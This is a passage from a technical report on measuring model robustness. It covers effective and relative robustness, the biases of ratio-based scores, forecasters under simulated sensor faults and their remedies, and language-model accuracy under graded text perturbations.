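where $w$ and $b$ are the slope and intercept of the line, and expit turns log-odds back into an accuracy. Effective robustness is a model's actual accuracy on the shifted data minus the accuracy that the baseline predicts:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

Suppose the fit gives $w=1$ and $b=-\ln 3$, so the shift divides an ordinary model's odds by three. H's clean accuracy of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75%. H actually reaches 76%, so its effective robustness is +1 point. G's clean accuracy of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, which become 1.33 to 1, or 57%. G actually reaches 75%, so its effective robustness is +18 points.

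Relative robustness judges a change to a model, such as an extra training step. If $f'$ is the changed version of model $f$, it is the gain in shifted accuracy:

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f')-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)$$

Suppose G is H after special training for robustness. Its relative robustness is 75 − 76 = −1 point, because it does slightly worse than H on the shifted data. G has much higher effective robustness, but it also does ten points worse on clean data. Taori and colleagues therefore expect a useful method to score above zero on both effective and relative robustness.

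Some methods fail this requirement. In one video test, a model gets credit for a scene only if it is right on every one of up to 20 similar neighbouring frames. Versions of ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the model, had an average effective robustness of +4.3 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, so the ordinary ResNet-50 still did better on this test.

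Other methods improve robustness without raising clean accuracy, at least on some tests. A ResNet-50 trained on images distorted by two techniques, DeepAugment and AugMix, averages 58.3% on the corrupted images, 16.7 points more than the ordinary version. Its clean accuracy is almost the same (75.8% against 76.1%), so clean accuracy can't explain the gain. Such gains may or may not carry over to natural shifts.

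### A model that always gives the same answer

The road-sign model that labels every photograph "stop sign" is right 10% of the time, whatever the disturbance. The table shows its scores alongside those of G and H, calculated with the same baseline as before.

| Model | Clean | Shifted | Points lost | Accuracy kept | Error multiplied by | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 80% | 75% | 5 | 94% | 1.25 | +18 |
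| H | 90% | 76% | 14 | 84% | 2.4 | +1 |
| Always "stop sign" | 10% | 10% | 0 | 100% | 1.0 | +6 |

The useless model ranks first on three of the four robustness measures and above H on the fourth. Its effective robustness is positive because the baseline predicts an accuracy of 3.6%, well below the 10% expected from guessing. A straight line in log-odds doesn't account for guessing, so it shouldn't be extended to models that are barely better than chance.

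Nearly useless models also occur in practice. Taori and colleagues tested a ResNet-50, trained on out-of-focus images, that classifies only 31.9% of clean images correctly. Its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is +1.3 points, higher than the +1.1 of EfficientNet-L2, the most accurate model they tested, which classifies 88.3% correctly.

A constant answer is harder to notice when one class is very common. If 90% of patients are healthy, a model that always answers "healthy" has 90% accuracy however noisy the records are. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), a study of shifts in tabular data, warns that accuracy may not be sensitive enough in such cases and uses the macro F1 score instead. The F1 score for a class combines the share of its cases that the model identifies with the share of predictions of that class that are correct, and macro F1 is the average of these scores over all classes.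 The constant model scores 0.95 for healthy patients and 0 for sick ones, so its macro F1 is 0.47.

### Ratios that favour weak models

The ratio of disturbed error to clean error can also make a weak model look more robust than it is, even when the model responds to its input, as happened with SeasonalNaive on the road-traffic data. Suppose a disturbance adds 0.30 to the errors of two forecasters, whose clean errors are 0.25 and 0.50. The ratio is 2.2 for the first and 1.6 for the second, so the weaker forecaster looks more robust even though both errors rose by the same amount.

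| | Strong forecaster | Weak forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Error under the disturbance | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Relative performance (clean ÷ disturbed) | 0.45 | 0.63 |

The disturbance adds 0.30 to the error of both forecasters, and the strong one is more accurate throughout. The weak one has the better relative performance only because 0.30 is a smaller fraction of its larger clean error. Windmann and colleagues report a real example on the Beijing air-quality data, where Chronos-2, a large pretrained forecaster, had the second-lowest worst ratio of the seven models, although its clean error only matched that of repeating the last reading.

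A useful check from Brandt and colleagues is to compare the model with a naive predictor. Dividing the naive predictor's error by the model's clean error gives the model's headroom, the factor by which its error can grow before it is no better than the naive predictor. Suppose the naive error in the example is 0.70. The strong forecaster has a headroom of 2.8 and its error grows by a factor of 2.2, so it is still better than the naive predictor. The weak forecaster's error grows by a factor of only 1.6, but its headroom is 1.4, so it is now worse. The naive predictor should be one that the disturbance can't affect, such as a constant forecast of the long-run average.

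Ratios of accuracies have the opposite bias. *BRUCE* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about scientific images, defines degradation as one minus the ratio of disturbed to clean accuracy. A loss of ten points counts as 11% for a model that starts at 90% and as 20% for one that starts at 50%. Near chance, however, this measure also understates the loss. On questions with four options, a model that falls from 30% to 25% has lost its entire advantage over guessing, but its degradation is only 17%.

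Robustness can be scored as the share of cases a model got right on clean data that it still gets right under a disturbance. This score still depends partly on inherent performance, because a stronger model also gets harder cases right on clean data, and those are often the first it gets wrong under a disturbance. Suppose a weak model gets 50 easy photographs right and still gets 48 of them right under noise, which is 96%. A strong model gets the same 50 right plus 40 hard ones, and under noise it still gets 49 easy and 28 hard ones right, which is 86%. The strong model scores lower even though it did better on the easy photographs. A tester can avoid this by comparing the two models only on the photographs that both got right on clean data.

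Cases that a model got wrong on clean data need a separate score. Sui and colleagues found that as corruption became more severe, their reliability score worsened on questions that models had originally answered correctly and improved by a smaller amount on those they had answered wrongly. In an overall average, the improvement offsets part of the decline.

### The choice of baseline

Effective robustness avoids the biases of simple ratios, but the result depends on which models and which clean test set define the baseline. The dispute over CLIP models, which learn by matching images to their captions, shows how much this choice matters. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) describes them as far above the baseline for ImageNet classifiers. It also rules out training set size as the cause, because changing size alone doesn't alter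 effective robustness.

Shi and colleagues showed that the advantage can reverse when the clean test set changes. They compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images. The YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models' line when ImageNet was the clean test set, but the ImageNet models were mostly above the YFCC models' line when held-out YFCC images were used instead. Each group looked robust when the clean test didn't match its training data, because a low clean score leads to a low predicted score, which is easy to exceed.

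They therefore predict shifted accuracy from two clean accuracies, $x$ and $y$, one for each source of training data:

$$\beta(x,y)=\operatorname{expit}\big(w_x\operatorname{logit}(x)+w_y\operatorname{logit}(y)+b\big)$$

For CLIP models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images, average effective robustness fell from 5.96 points to zero. However, the fit was based partly on those models, and a closer fit pulls their scores towards zero, so a test on models left out of the fit is more convincing. In one such test, the average for published CLIP models trained on LAION fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions.

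These models still recognise sketches better than ImageNet classifiers with the same ImageNet accuracy, as the original baseline shows, but the new baseline suggests that their training images explain most of the difference. An operator choosing a model for sketches needs only each model's accuracy on sketches, which doesn't depend on a baseline. The new method requires knowing what each model was trained on, and outsiders don't have that information for many commercial models.

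### When clean accuracy fails to predict shifted accuracy

Effective robustness also requires a baseline, which some disturbances lack. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on corrupted copies. The line's $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy on the corrupted copies that it explains, was 0.99 for fog and 0.94 for brightness. Gaussian noise, one of the most common injected disturbances, did not produce a clear line.

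On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting tumours, models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals' images scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital. Much of this variation remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs. A line fitted to the two accuracies would therefore be of little use for predicting how an ordinary model would score on the new hospital's images.

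A classifier may learn a shortcut, such as recognising cows by the grass around them, which helps on familiar data and fails elsewhere. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive the conditions under which a shifted test set exposes such shortcuts. Under these conditions, higher clean accuracy no longer goes with higher shifted accuracy. On most of the leading test sets they examined, the two still rise together along the usual line, which suggests that these sets are poor tests for shortcuts.

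An average can also hide a subset of the data on which the correlation between clean and shifted accuracy is negative. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones, and tested them on 71,433 images from a hospital system that was not in the training data. Across models, the correlation was 0.86 on the full set of new images. On a subset containing 55,000 of them, it was −0.60, so models that did better on clean data tended to do worse on that subset.

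A model can be more accurate than another overall and still be less accurate on a group that makes up most of the images. Suppose 77% of the images are in one group and 23% are in another. The first model gets 70% of the larger group and 90% of the smaller group right, while the second gets 72% and 70%. Overall, the first model gets 74.6% right and the second gets 71.5%.

The researchers found the subset by searching for a negative correlation, so its existence alone would prove little. But the correlation was also negative for models not used in the search, and neither random subsets nor the most difficult images gave the same result. Such subsets can be small. Only about 6% to 8% of the images in PACS, a set of photographs, paintings and drawings, showed a clear reversal. It is also uncertain whether a hospital would ever receive a group of patients resembling the X-ray subset.

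*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) describes another weak link. Researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10, froze everything except a new output stage, and tested them on classes of object they had not seen. Standard measures on the original data predicted the results only weakly, while some measures of how a network arranges images internally predicted them better. However, all the networks had a clean accuracy between 88% and 95%, a narrow range that makes any correlation with clean accuracy harder to detect. Learning new classes is also a different task from recognising familiar ones in noise.

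### Which figure answers which decision

A degradation score alone isn't enough to judge whether a change improved a model. Windmann and colleagues tested two changes on the road-traffic data, and on average both made the worst ratio larger. RevIN, which rescales each stretch of readings before the forecast, lowered the clean error by 0.063 but raised the error under faults by 0.071. The other change, a form of adversarial training, lowered both errors, but the clean error fell proportionally more. An operator who expects faults would reject RevIN but might well adopt the adversarial training, and needs to see both errors to tell the two changes apart.

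For a single disturbance, any two of clean performance, disturbed performance and degradation determine the third, but all three are worth reporting because each helps with a different decision.

| Decision | Figure to use |
|---|---|
| Which model to run on inputs that are almost always clean | Clean performance |
| Which model to run under a known fault | Performance under that fault |
| Whether to repair the sensors | Performance lost to the fault |
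| Whether a training method helped | Clean and disturbed performance, before and after |
| Whether a model is unusually robust for its accuracy | Effective robustness, if a reliable baseline exists |

Degradation is most useful to an operator who is deciding whether to make repairs. If the shift in the first example came from dirty camera lenses, cleaning them would raise G's accuracy by five points and H's by fourteen. The two models are almost equally accurate with dirty lenses, so an operator couldn't tell from those accuracies alone that cleaning would help H nearly three times as much.

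## Do the most accurate forecasters stay ahead when sensors fail?

The most accurate forecasters often fall behind when sensors fail. On three of the four datasets in SensorFault-Bench, the forecaster with the lowest error on clean data lost its lead under sensor faults, though usually by a small margin. In an earlier study of nine forecasters, the most accurate model had the worst robustness score, but that score is a ratio of errors, which favours models that are weak to begin with.

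### Nine forecasters on six industrial datasets

In their 2025 study, Windmann and colleagues trained nine kinds of model to forecast the next 30 time steps from the previous 90, then tested them with the framework's ten disturbances. They used six datasets. Two contain readings from electricity transformers, one taken hourly and the other every 15 minutes. The other four cover the electricity use of 321 customers, a water-circulation test rig, a scaled-down water treatment plant, and the water supply of a German state.

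The table gives averages over the six datasets, with the standard deviation across datasets after the ± sign. A robustness score of 1 would mean the disturbances had no effect.

| Model | Type | Clean test MSE | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | Linear | 0.259 ± 0.181 | 0.275 ± 0.246 |
| Informer | Attention | 0.355 ± 0.201 | 0.475 ± 0.267 |
| Transformer | Attention | 0.358 ± 0.212 | 0.475 ± 0.258 |
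| RIMs | Recurrent, in modules | 0.387 ± 0.225 | 0.589 ± 0.286 |
| MLP | Plain neural network | 0.392 ± 0.246 | 0.458 ± 0.249 |
| TCN | Convolutional | 0.436 ± 0.283 | 0.450 ± 0.281 |
| GRU | Recurrent | 0.462 ± 0.321 | 0.595 ± 0.354 |
| LSTM | Recurrent | 0.502 ± 0.368 | 0.641 ± 0.341 |
| Mamba | State-space | 0.718 ± 0.730 | 0.519 ± 0.380 |

DLinear, which fits linear models to the trend and the seasonal pattern, has the lowest error on clean data and the lowest robustness score. The LSTM, which processes the series one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps, has the highest robustness score but nearly twice DLinear's error on clean data. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between accuracy and robustness is −0.58, where −1 would mean the two rankings are exactly reversed. With only nine models, a correlation this strong could arise by chance.

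The gap of 0.37 between DLinear and the LSTM is harder to dismiss as chance. If the two averages were independent, chance would typically produce a gap of about 0.17. However, the comparison uses only six datasets, two of which describe electrical transformers, and the researchers trained each model with a single random seed.

Even so, DLinear was probably still a better forecaster than the LSTM under most disturbances, because its error would have to almost double to match the LSTM's error on clean data. If all ten disturbances did equal harm, DLinear's score would mean a relative performance of 0.88 under each one, which would raise its error from 0.26 to about 0.29. The same calculation puts the LSTM's error at about 0.52. These figures are rough, because the harm is uneven and an average of ratios can't be converted back into errors exactly.

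Missing data did the most harm overall, but it affected the recurrent models and Mamba less than the others. Windmann and colleagues suggest that recurrent models rely mostly on the latest readings, so a fault earlier in the window affects them less. That would help with a gap in the middle of the data, but not with an offset or noise that affects every reading, including the latest.

The recurrent models also did badly on later, undisturbed data. Between the validation data and the test data that immediately follow, DLinear's error rose from 0.217 to 0.259, while the LSTM's rose from 0.258 to 0.502. Some increase is expected because the researchers chose each model's settings on the validation data. Still, the LSTM's decline was nearly the worst of any model, even though it had the best score for injected faults. Because its error on the clean test data was already high, any further increase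 also looks small as a ratio.

According to the text, Mamba "performed poorly both in forecasting accuracy and robustness", but the table supports only the remark about accuracy. Mamba's robustness score is the fourth highest of the nine, above those of the Transformer and the Informer, whose robustness the text describes as moderate. Mamba's clean error has a standard deviation larger than its average, which suggests that it failed badly on one or two datasets.

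### Seven forecasters in SensorFault-Bench

SensorFault-Bench reports errors under faults as well as ratios, so it can show whether the most accurate model stays ahead. On two datasets, its models forecast a single quantity six hours ahead. One uses 12 inputs to forecast fine-particle pollution in Beijing, and the other uses 65 to forecast a wind turbine's power output. On the other two datasets, the models forecast the readings of every sensor 96 hours ahead, with seven sensors on an electricity transformer and 862 on Californian freeways.

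Five of the seven forecasters learn from each dataset's training data: DLinear, GRU, the convolutional ModernTCN, the transformer PatchTST, and TSMixer, which consists of plain neural-network layers. The other two, SeasonalNaive and the pretrained Chronos-2, do not. SeasonalNaive repeats the last reading on the Beijing and wind-turbine data and the previous day's readings on the other two datasets.

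For every trained model, Windmann and colleagues tried up to 40 settings and kept the version with the lowest error on clean validation data, as a developer might who doesn't yet know which faults will occur. The table shows each model's error on clean data before the arrow and its error under its most harmful fault, averaged over all severities, after it. The lowest error on each side of the arrow is in bold in each column.

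| Model | Beijing air | Wind turbine | Transformer | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeasonalNaive | 0.353 → 0.477 | 0.389 → 0.514 | 0.634 → 0.817 | 1.270 → 1.537 |
| DLinear | 0.329 → 0.536 | 0.340 → 0.428 | 0.438 → **0.548** | 0.684 → 0.806 |
| GRU | **0.281** → **0.352** | 0.346 → **0.368** | 0.664 → 0.707 | 0.726 → 0.932 |
| ModernTCN | 0.301 → 0.452 | **0.336** → 0.397 | 0.462 → 0.562 | 0.575 → **0.728** |
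| TSMixer | 0.359 → 0.414 | 0.353 → 0.443 | 0.475 → 0.555 | 0.631 → 0.814 |
| PatchTST | 0.338 → 0.465 | 0.354 → 0.426 | **0.431** → 0.566 | **0.453** → 0.759 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.349 → 0.429 | 0.401 → 0.466 | 0.496 → 0.718 | 0.602 → 1.150 |

GRU remains the most accurate model on the Beijing data when sensors fail, but the ranking below it changes. TSMixer moves from last to second, and DLinear from third to last. The rank correlation between clean error and error under faults is 0.11 on this dataset, compared with 0.64 to 0.71 on the other three.

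On the wind-turbine data, ModernTCN and DLinear are slightly more accurate than GRU on clean readings. GRU's error is at most 0.368 under all eight faults, while ModernTCN's reaches 0.397 under noise. GRU is thus 3% less accurate on clean readings, but its error is at least 7% lower than ModernTCN's when the sensors are noisy. If noise is the only fault and its severities are equally likely, GRU has the lower average error once noise is present about a quarter of the time, or possibly less.

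Giving up accuracy on clean data for robustness is much less worthwhile on the traffic data. PatchTST has by far the lowest error on clean data, and ModernTCN's is 27% higher. Missing data raises PatchTST's error by 68%, but ModernTCN's error is then only 4% lower. ModernTCN has the lower average error only if data are missing at least about 80% of the time, so PatchTST is the better choice for most operators.

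On the transformer data, PatchTST drops from first to fourth under faults, but the top four models are then within 0.018 of each other, so the choice among them matters little in practice.

### Where the studies agree

In both benchmarks, clean error is a poor guide to degradation. The results for DLinear are mixed. It was the least robust of nine models in the 2025 benchmark, and in SensorFault-Bench it degraded the most on the Beijing data. But it degraded the least of all seven models on the traffic data and had the lowest error under faults on the transformer data, so it would be wrong to call it fragile in general.

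Recurrent models are more robust across the two studies. GRU had the second-highest robustness score in 2025 and the lowest ratio of fault error to clean error on two of the four SensorFault-Bench datasets. This low ratio was a real advantage on the wind turbine but not on the transformer, where GRU's clean error (0.664) was higher than that of repeating the previous day (0.634). When a model uses its inputs so poorly, sensor faults add little to its error.

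In the tests of virtual sensors by Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, ModernTCN was the best model on clean data but the least robust. In SensorFault-Bench, it did not degrade the most on any dataset. The ranking on clean data therefore differs from the ranking by robustness in both studies, but the least robust architecture is not the same.

These studies are also less independent than they look, because the two benchmarks share a lead author and Brandt, Dix and Manca all co-wrote SensorFault-Bench. Dix and Manca's 2023 work, as Windmann and colleagues describe it, applied gradually worsening data faults to models that classify industrial time series. It is a precedent for the method, but its classification scores can't be compared with forecasting errors.

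### Nearly tied versions of one model

Even within a single architecture, choosing a model by its error on clean data can produce one that is not robust. Windmann and colleagues repeated the search for settings with three seeds, and the PatchTST models selected on the Beijing data all had a clean error between 0.330 and 0.338. Their worst ratios were 1.38, 1.35 and 3.46.

To find out why, they looked at the 14 versions from the third search whose clean validation error was within 3% of the best. Four combined a wide network with a high learning rate, the step size in training. These four were most sensitive to spikes and had an average worst ratio of 2.39. The other ten were most sensitive to noise and had an average worst ratio of 1.33. On clean test data the two groups were nearly equal, with average errors of 0.340 and 0.336.

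The version with the lowest error on clean validation data was one of the four. The runner-up's clean error was 0.7% higher, but its error under its worst fault was 0.456, compared with 1.154 for the winner. A developer who looked only at clean error would have had no reason to prefer the runner-up. Running the simulated faults on the leading few versions before choosing would have revealed the difference.

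D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in fifty image classifiers, which tied on clean photographs but differed on pixelated ones. Unlike those classifiers, the 14 forecasters had different settings, so a developer may be able to learn which settings to avoid. The only other large variation between seeds was in TSMixer's worst ratio on the wind-turbine data, which ranged from 1.13 to 1.47.

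### Chronos-2

Chronos-2 is pretrained, which makes it attractive to operators with little data or no time to train a model, but on every dataset it had either a high clean error or poor robustness. In Beijing its clean error only matched that of repeating the last reading, and on the wind turbine its clean error was slightly higher (0.401 against 0.389).

On the traffic data, Chronos-2 ranked better on clean inputs, with the third-lowest error. But stuck sensors nearly doubled that error to 1.150, and only SeasonalNaive did worse. Faults that didn't remove information raised Chronos-2's error much less. The most harmful value fault, a category that includes noise and drift, raised it by 12%, and the most harmful timing fault by 32%. On the transformer data, the corresponding increases were 15% and 18%, compared with 45% for a stuck sensor.

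Windmann and colleagues offer a possible explanation. A frozen sensor sends plausible readings without a warning, so the model has to infer from context whether the sensor has failed or conditions are stable. Unlike Chronos-2, a model trained on the same road network has learned how traffic there normally varies. They did not test this explanation. One test would be to label the frozen readings in the model's input and see whether its forecasts recover.

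Chronos-2 is the only pretrained forecaster in the benchmark, so these results may not apply to others. Windmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Toner and colleagues that gives the results on clean accuracy some outside support. The study found that several pretrained forecasters did worse than a seasonal naive forecast on cloud computing data, but it did not examine sensor faults.

### Why different faults matter on different tasks

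Noise and other value faults did the most harm to nearly every model on the Beijing and wind-turbine data. On the transformer and traffic data, stuck sensors and missing data were worst for all seven models. The two pairs of datasets differ in several ways, including the number of sensors, the number of quantities to forecast and how far ahead to forecast them.

To separate two of these causes, Windmann and colleagues retrained the models on the transformer data in four versions of the task. The models forecast either all seven quantities or only the oil temperature, and either 96 or 6 hours ahead. The inputs and faults stayed the same. The table shows PatchTST's results.

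| Forecast | Hours ahead | Clean error | Worst ratio | Most harmful fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven quantities | 96 | 0.431 | 1.31 | Stuck sensor |
| All seven quantities | 6 | 0.243 | 1.35 | Stuck sensor |
| Oil temperature | 96 | 0.111 | 1.76 | Attenuation |
| Oil temperature | 6 | 0.018 | 6.22 | Attenuation |

The type of fault that harms a model most depends more on the target than on the forecast distance. At 96 hours, switching the target to oil temperature changed the most harmful fault from lost data to a wrong value for all seven models. At 6 hours, it did so for every model except DLinear, for which attenuation was already the worst fault. Changing the forecast distance altered the type of the worst fault in only one of fourteen comparisons.

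A likely reason is that oil temperature changes slowly. If its sensor freezes for a few hours, the frozen value is still close to the truth, so a forecast based on it loses little accuracy. Noise or a weakened signal distorts the latest reading, which is the most useful. The other six quantities are harder to predict from the last reading, so losing the recent pattern hurts their forecasts more. If this is right, the result depends on which quantity the model forecasts and not only on how many. A single fast-changing target might have behaved like the full set, but the experiment tried only oil temperature as a single target.

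The ratio of 6.22 is high mostly because the clean error is tiny. The naive forecaster shows the same effect. Noise adds similar amounts to its error in Beijing (0.124), on the wind turbine (0.125) and for oil temperature six hours ahead (0.139). The ratios are 1.35, 1.32 and 7.50, and the last is so much higher because the clean error for oil temperature is only 0.021. Whether an added error of 0.139 matters depends on how precisely the operator needs to know the oil temperature.

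### Testing remedies

SensorFault-Bench also tests remedies meant to make forecasters more robust. For each remedy, Windmann and colleagues train the same architecture on the same dataset with and without it, then subtract the scores. This keeps a remedy from seeming effective just because it was tried on a strong model. They test each remedy on all five trained architectures, except RevIN, which they test on four because PatchTST already has a similar step built in.

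One remedy, fault augmentation, trains the model on simulated faults. If the model trained on the same eight faults used for scoring, a good result might only show that it had learned to undo those eight. The benchmark therefore uses seven different faults for training: two kinds of drift that grow over time, two kinds of amplified signal, two ways of cutting off extreme readings, and short bursts of lost data. Some still resemble the scored faults, as a growing drift does a constant offset and bursts of lost data do a gap, so success would show only that the training carries over to similar faults.

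The table gives the average change in clean error, followed by the change in error under the worst fault. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Remedy | Beijing air | Wind turbine | Transformer | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | +0.004 / −0.038 | −0.005 / −0.026 | −0.005 / −0.005 | −0.020 / −0.016 |
| Fault augmentation | +0.005 / −0.007 | −0.001 / −0.008 | +0.003 / +0.002 | −0.013 / −0.026 |
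| Ensemble | −0.009 / −0.009 | −0.007 / −0.016 | −0.005 / −0.007 | −0.017 / −0.037 |
| RevIN | +0.005 / +0.025 | −0.001 / +0.037 | −0.045 / +0.010 | −0.063 / +0.071 |

Adversarial training trains the model on windows of readings altered to increase its error. These alterations don't imitate any sensor fault, but the method worked best where value faults did the most harm. On the Beijing data, it cut DLinear's error under faults from 0.536 to about 0.425 and left its error on clean data almost unchanged. With all three seeds, it lowered the average worst ratio on the Beijing and wind-turbine data, had almost no effect on the transformer, and raised the ratio slightly on the traffic data. Resistance to small changes in value seems to help little when readings are missing.

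The effect of fault augmentation depended on the seed in the Beijing and wind-turbine data but was more consistent in the traffic data, where it lowered the average worst ratio by 0.009 to 0.043 with every seed. This improvement came entirely from PatchTST, whose ratio fell by 0.087 to 0.244. The other four architectures were slightly worse on average with every seed. Operators with data like these therefore have a good reason to try fault augmentation if they use PatchTST, but not if they use GRU.

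An ensemble averages the forecasts of several models. It lowered the average clean error on all four datasets with all three seeds, and the average error under faults in 11 of those 12 cases. The worst ratio mostly changed little, so the benefit came largely from better forecasting in general. This makes sense because all the models receive the same faulty readings. If a drifting thermometer makes every forecast two degrees too high, the average will also be two degrees too high.

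RevIN showed the clearest trade-off between performance on clean data and performance on faulty data. It lowered the clean error considerably on the transformer and traffic data, but it raised the average worst ratio on all four datasets, by 0.053 to 0.267. It also raised the average error under faults on every dataset with every seed.

How RevIN works suggests why. For each sensor, it subtracts the current window's average and divides by the window's standard deviation. The model makes its forecast on this scale, and RevIN then converts the forecast back. Suppose a thermometer's window averages 20 °C, and drift adds 1.5 °C to every reading. RevIN subtracts 21.5 instead of 20, so the model receives the same input as it would without the fault. RevIN adds 21.5 back, and every forecast is 1.5 °C too high. If the thermometer is stuck at 23 °C for the whole window, the standard deviation is zero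 and the forecast becomes a nearly flat line at 23 °C.

RevIN's designers wanted forecasts to follow real changes in level, and the gains on clean data suggest that this works. But the method also makes forecasts follow false changes in level. This may explain why drift and stuck sensors did more relative harm with RevIN on all four datasets, although Windmann and colleagues did not isolate the mechanism.

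RevIN can raise the ratio of error under faults to clean error and still improve forecasts in both conditions. For GRU on the transformer data, it lowered the clean error by 0.141 and the error under faults by 0.040. The ratio rose from 1.06 to about 1.27 only because the clean error fell further.

Three other remedies did not change the overall conclusion. Training with random noise matched adversarial training's effect on the worst ratio in Beijing, but raised the average error on clean data by 0.026. Averaging a trained model's forecasts over randomly altered inputs had little effect. A loss function designed to be less sensitive to outliers raised the average error under faults on three of the four datasets, by as much as 0.102.

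All these results come from versions that the researchers selected on clean data. As a check, they also selected each remedy's versions by their error under the worst fault on disturbed validation data, which changed the choice in 18 of 28 searches. Fault augmentation's average reduction in the worst ratio grew from 0.039 to 0.090 in Beijing and from 0.025 to 0.065 on the traffic data, but its 0.013 improvement in clean error on the traffic data disappeared. The researchers used the same eight faults to select and score the models, so the check resembles the situation of an operator who already knows which faults to expect.

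## Do language models become robust simply by becoming better?

Improving language models makes them only partly robust. They give steadier answers on tasks they have nearly mastered, and the strongest models of late 2026 tend to lose less accuracy than weaker ones when a tester disturbs their input. But models that are equally accurate on undisturbed input can differ widely in how much accuracy they lose when it is disturbed, and their robustness ranking changes from task to task. Researchers disagree about whether robustness still needs separate testing, partly because they use the word to mean different things.

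### Disturbing text by degrees

Some changes to text are easy to grade by the share of words they affect. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered 5, 10, 20 or 30% of the words in a question by one character each. They tested four small models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-2-9B) on four sets of reasoning questions. Average accuracy fell from 74% on clean questions to below 40% when 30% of the words were altered. The losses were steepest on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where typos that hit a neighbouring key reduced accuracy to 62% at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Fillers such as "um" and "you know" barely reduced accuracy at any level.

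The difference probably arises because models receive text as tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. An added "um" is a familiar token and leaves the other words unchanged, while a typo breaks a familiar word into rare fragments. Zhu and colleagues found that the more a question was fragmented, the more likely a right answer was to become wrong. Their direct comparison is less convincing because chance could explain the gap. With prompts of equal length, Llama-3.1-8B solved 66.2% of 500 problems after neutral padding and 64.2% after keyboard typos.

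Irrelevant context can be graded by the number of irrelevant statements. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) adds up to 128 irrelevant rules to a four-step deduction. Gemma 3 27B and gpt-oss-20b still solved every problem with 128 added rules, while DeepSeek-R1-14B's accuracy dropped to 65% with 64. Irrelevant statements also lengthen the prompt, which could itself lower accuracy. To test this, *QMFOL* (2026), a benchmark of generated logic problems, added 600 tokens of neutral text instead of distracting rules. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell only from 76.7% to 75.7%, so length explains little of the loss that distractors cause.

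Paraphrase has no natural unit. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, uses the share of the characters that changed:

$$\text{magnitude}=1-\frac{2M}{T}$$

Here $M$ is the number of matching characters and $T$ is the combined length of the original and altered texts. A language model writes the altered questions, and it doesn't always change them as much as the tester requests. Golsefid therefore measures each question after generation and assigns it to the level it reached. For example, a paraphrase requested at level 3 counts as level 2 if it measures as level 2, so the degradation curve is based on the measured strength of the alterations.

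The measure is reproducible, but it doesn't track difficulty. Adding 200 characters of irrelevant text to a 200-character problem gives a magnitude of 0.33. Mistyping one letter in each of ten words gives only 0.05, though it may lower accuracy more. Golsefid sets separate level boundaries for each kind of change, so level 3 typos and level 3 padding have no unit in common. The same is true of the levels in ImageNet-C.

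### Does the right answer survive?

Zhu and colleagues report that numbers dominate the failures on GSM8K. A typo in a number may make a question unanswerable, while a typo in a word like "metal" does not. If a swap turned 15 into 51, for example, the answer key was no longer correct.

Golsefid guards against this with several checks. A program confirms that every number is intact. For most kinds of change, one language model then checks that the new text still implies the original, and another judges whether the meaning is the same or the added material is irrelevant. These checks rejected 1,200 of 5,673 candidates and left 4,473 tests, all derived from 100 GSM8K problems.

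In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had three experts and GPT-5 look for changes that removed information a question needs. GPT-5 found five such changes in 2,400 altered questions. Splitting the phrase "greater than" can remove needed information, as can deleting a small word such as "of" from a statement about quantities.

The judge's verdict depends on what the tester asks. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, asked Llama 3.3-70B whether the altered text had the same meaning as the original. It answered yes for all the formatting changes but for only 74% of word-level changes such as typos, though the check used just six source texts. The question is also somewhat stricter than it needs to be, because a badly typed sentence can seem to mean something else and still have the same right answer.

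### Seven kinds of change at five levels

Golsefid sorts the tests into seven families. Six leave the correct answer unchanged: paraphrase, noise such as misspellings, formatting, irrelevant sentences, longer context, and conflicting instructions. The seventh makes the question unanswerable, so the model should refuse or point out the problem.

For each family, the collapse point is the lowest level $k$ at which accuracy drops below 80% of the model's own clean accuracy:

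$$\mathrm{CP}=\min\{k:\ \mathrm{acc}(L_k)<0.80\times\mathrm{acc}(L_0)\}$$

The threshold is about 78% for o4-mini, whose clean accuracy is 98%, and about 58% for Phi-4-mini, whose clean accuracy is 72%. The lower part of the table gives the level at which each model collapses.

| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 98% | 94% | 89% | 72% |
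| Accuracy at level 5, all families | 65% | 46% | 41% | 41% |
| Paraphrase | none | none | none | none |
| Noise | none | none | none | 2 |
| Formatting | none | none | none | none |
| Irrelevant sentences | none | none | 1 | none |
| Longer context | none | none | 3 | none |
| Conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Unanswerable questions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

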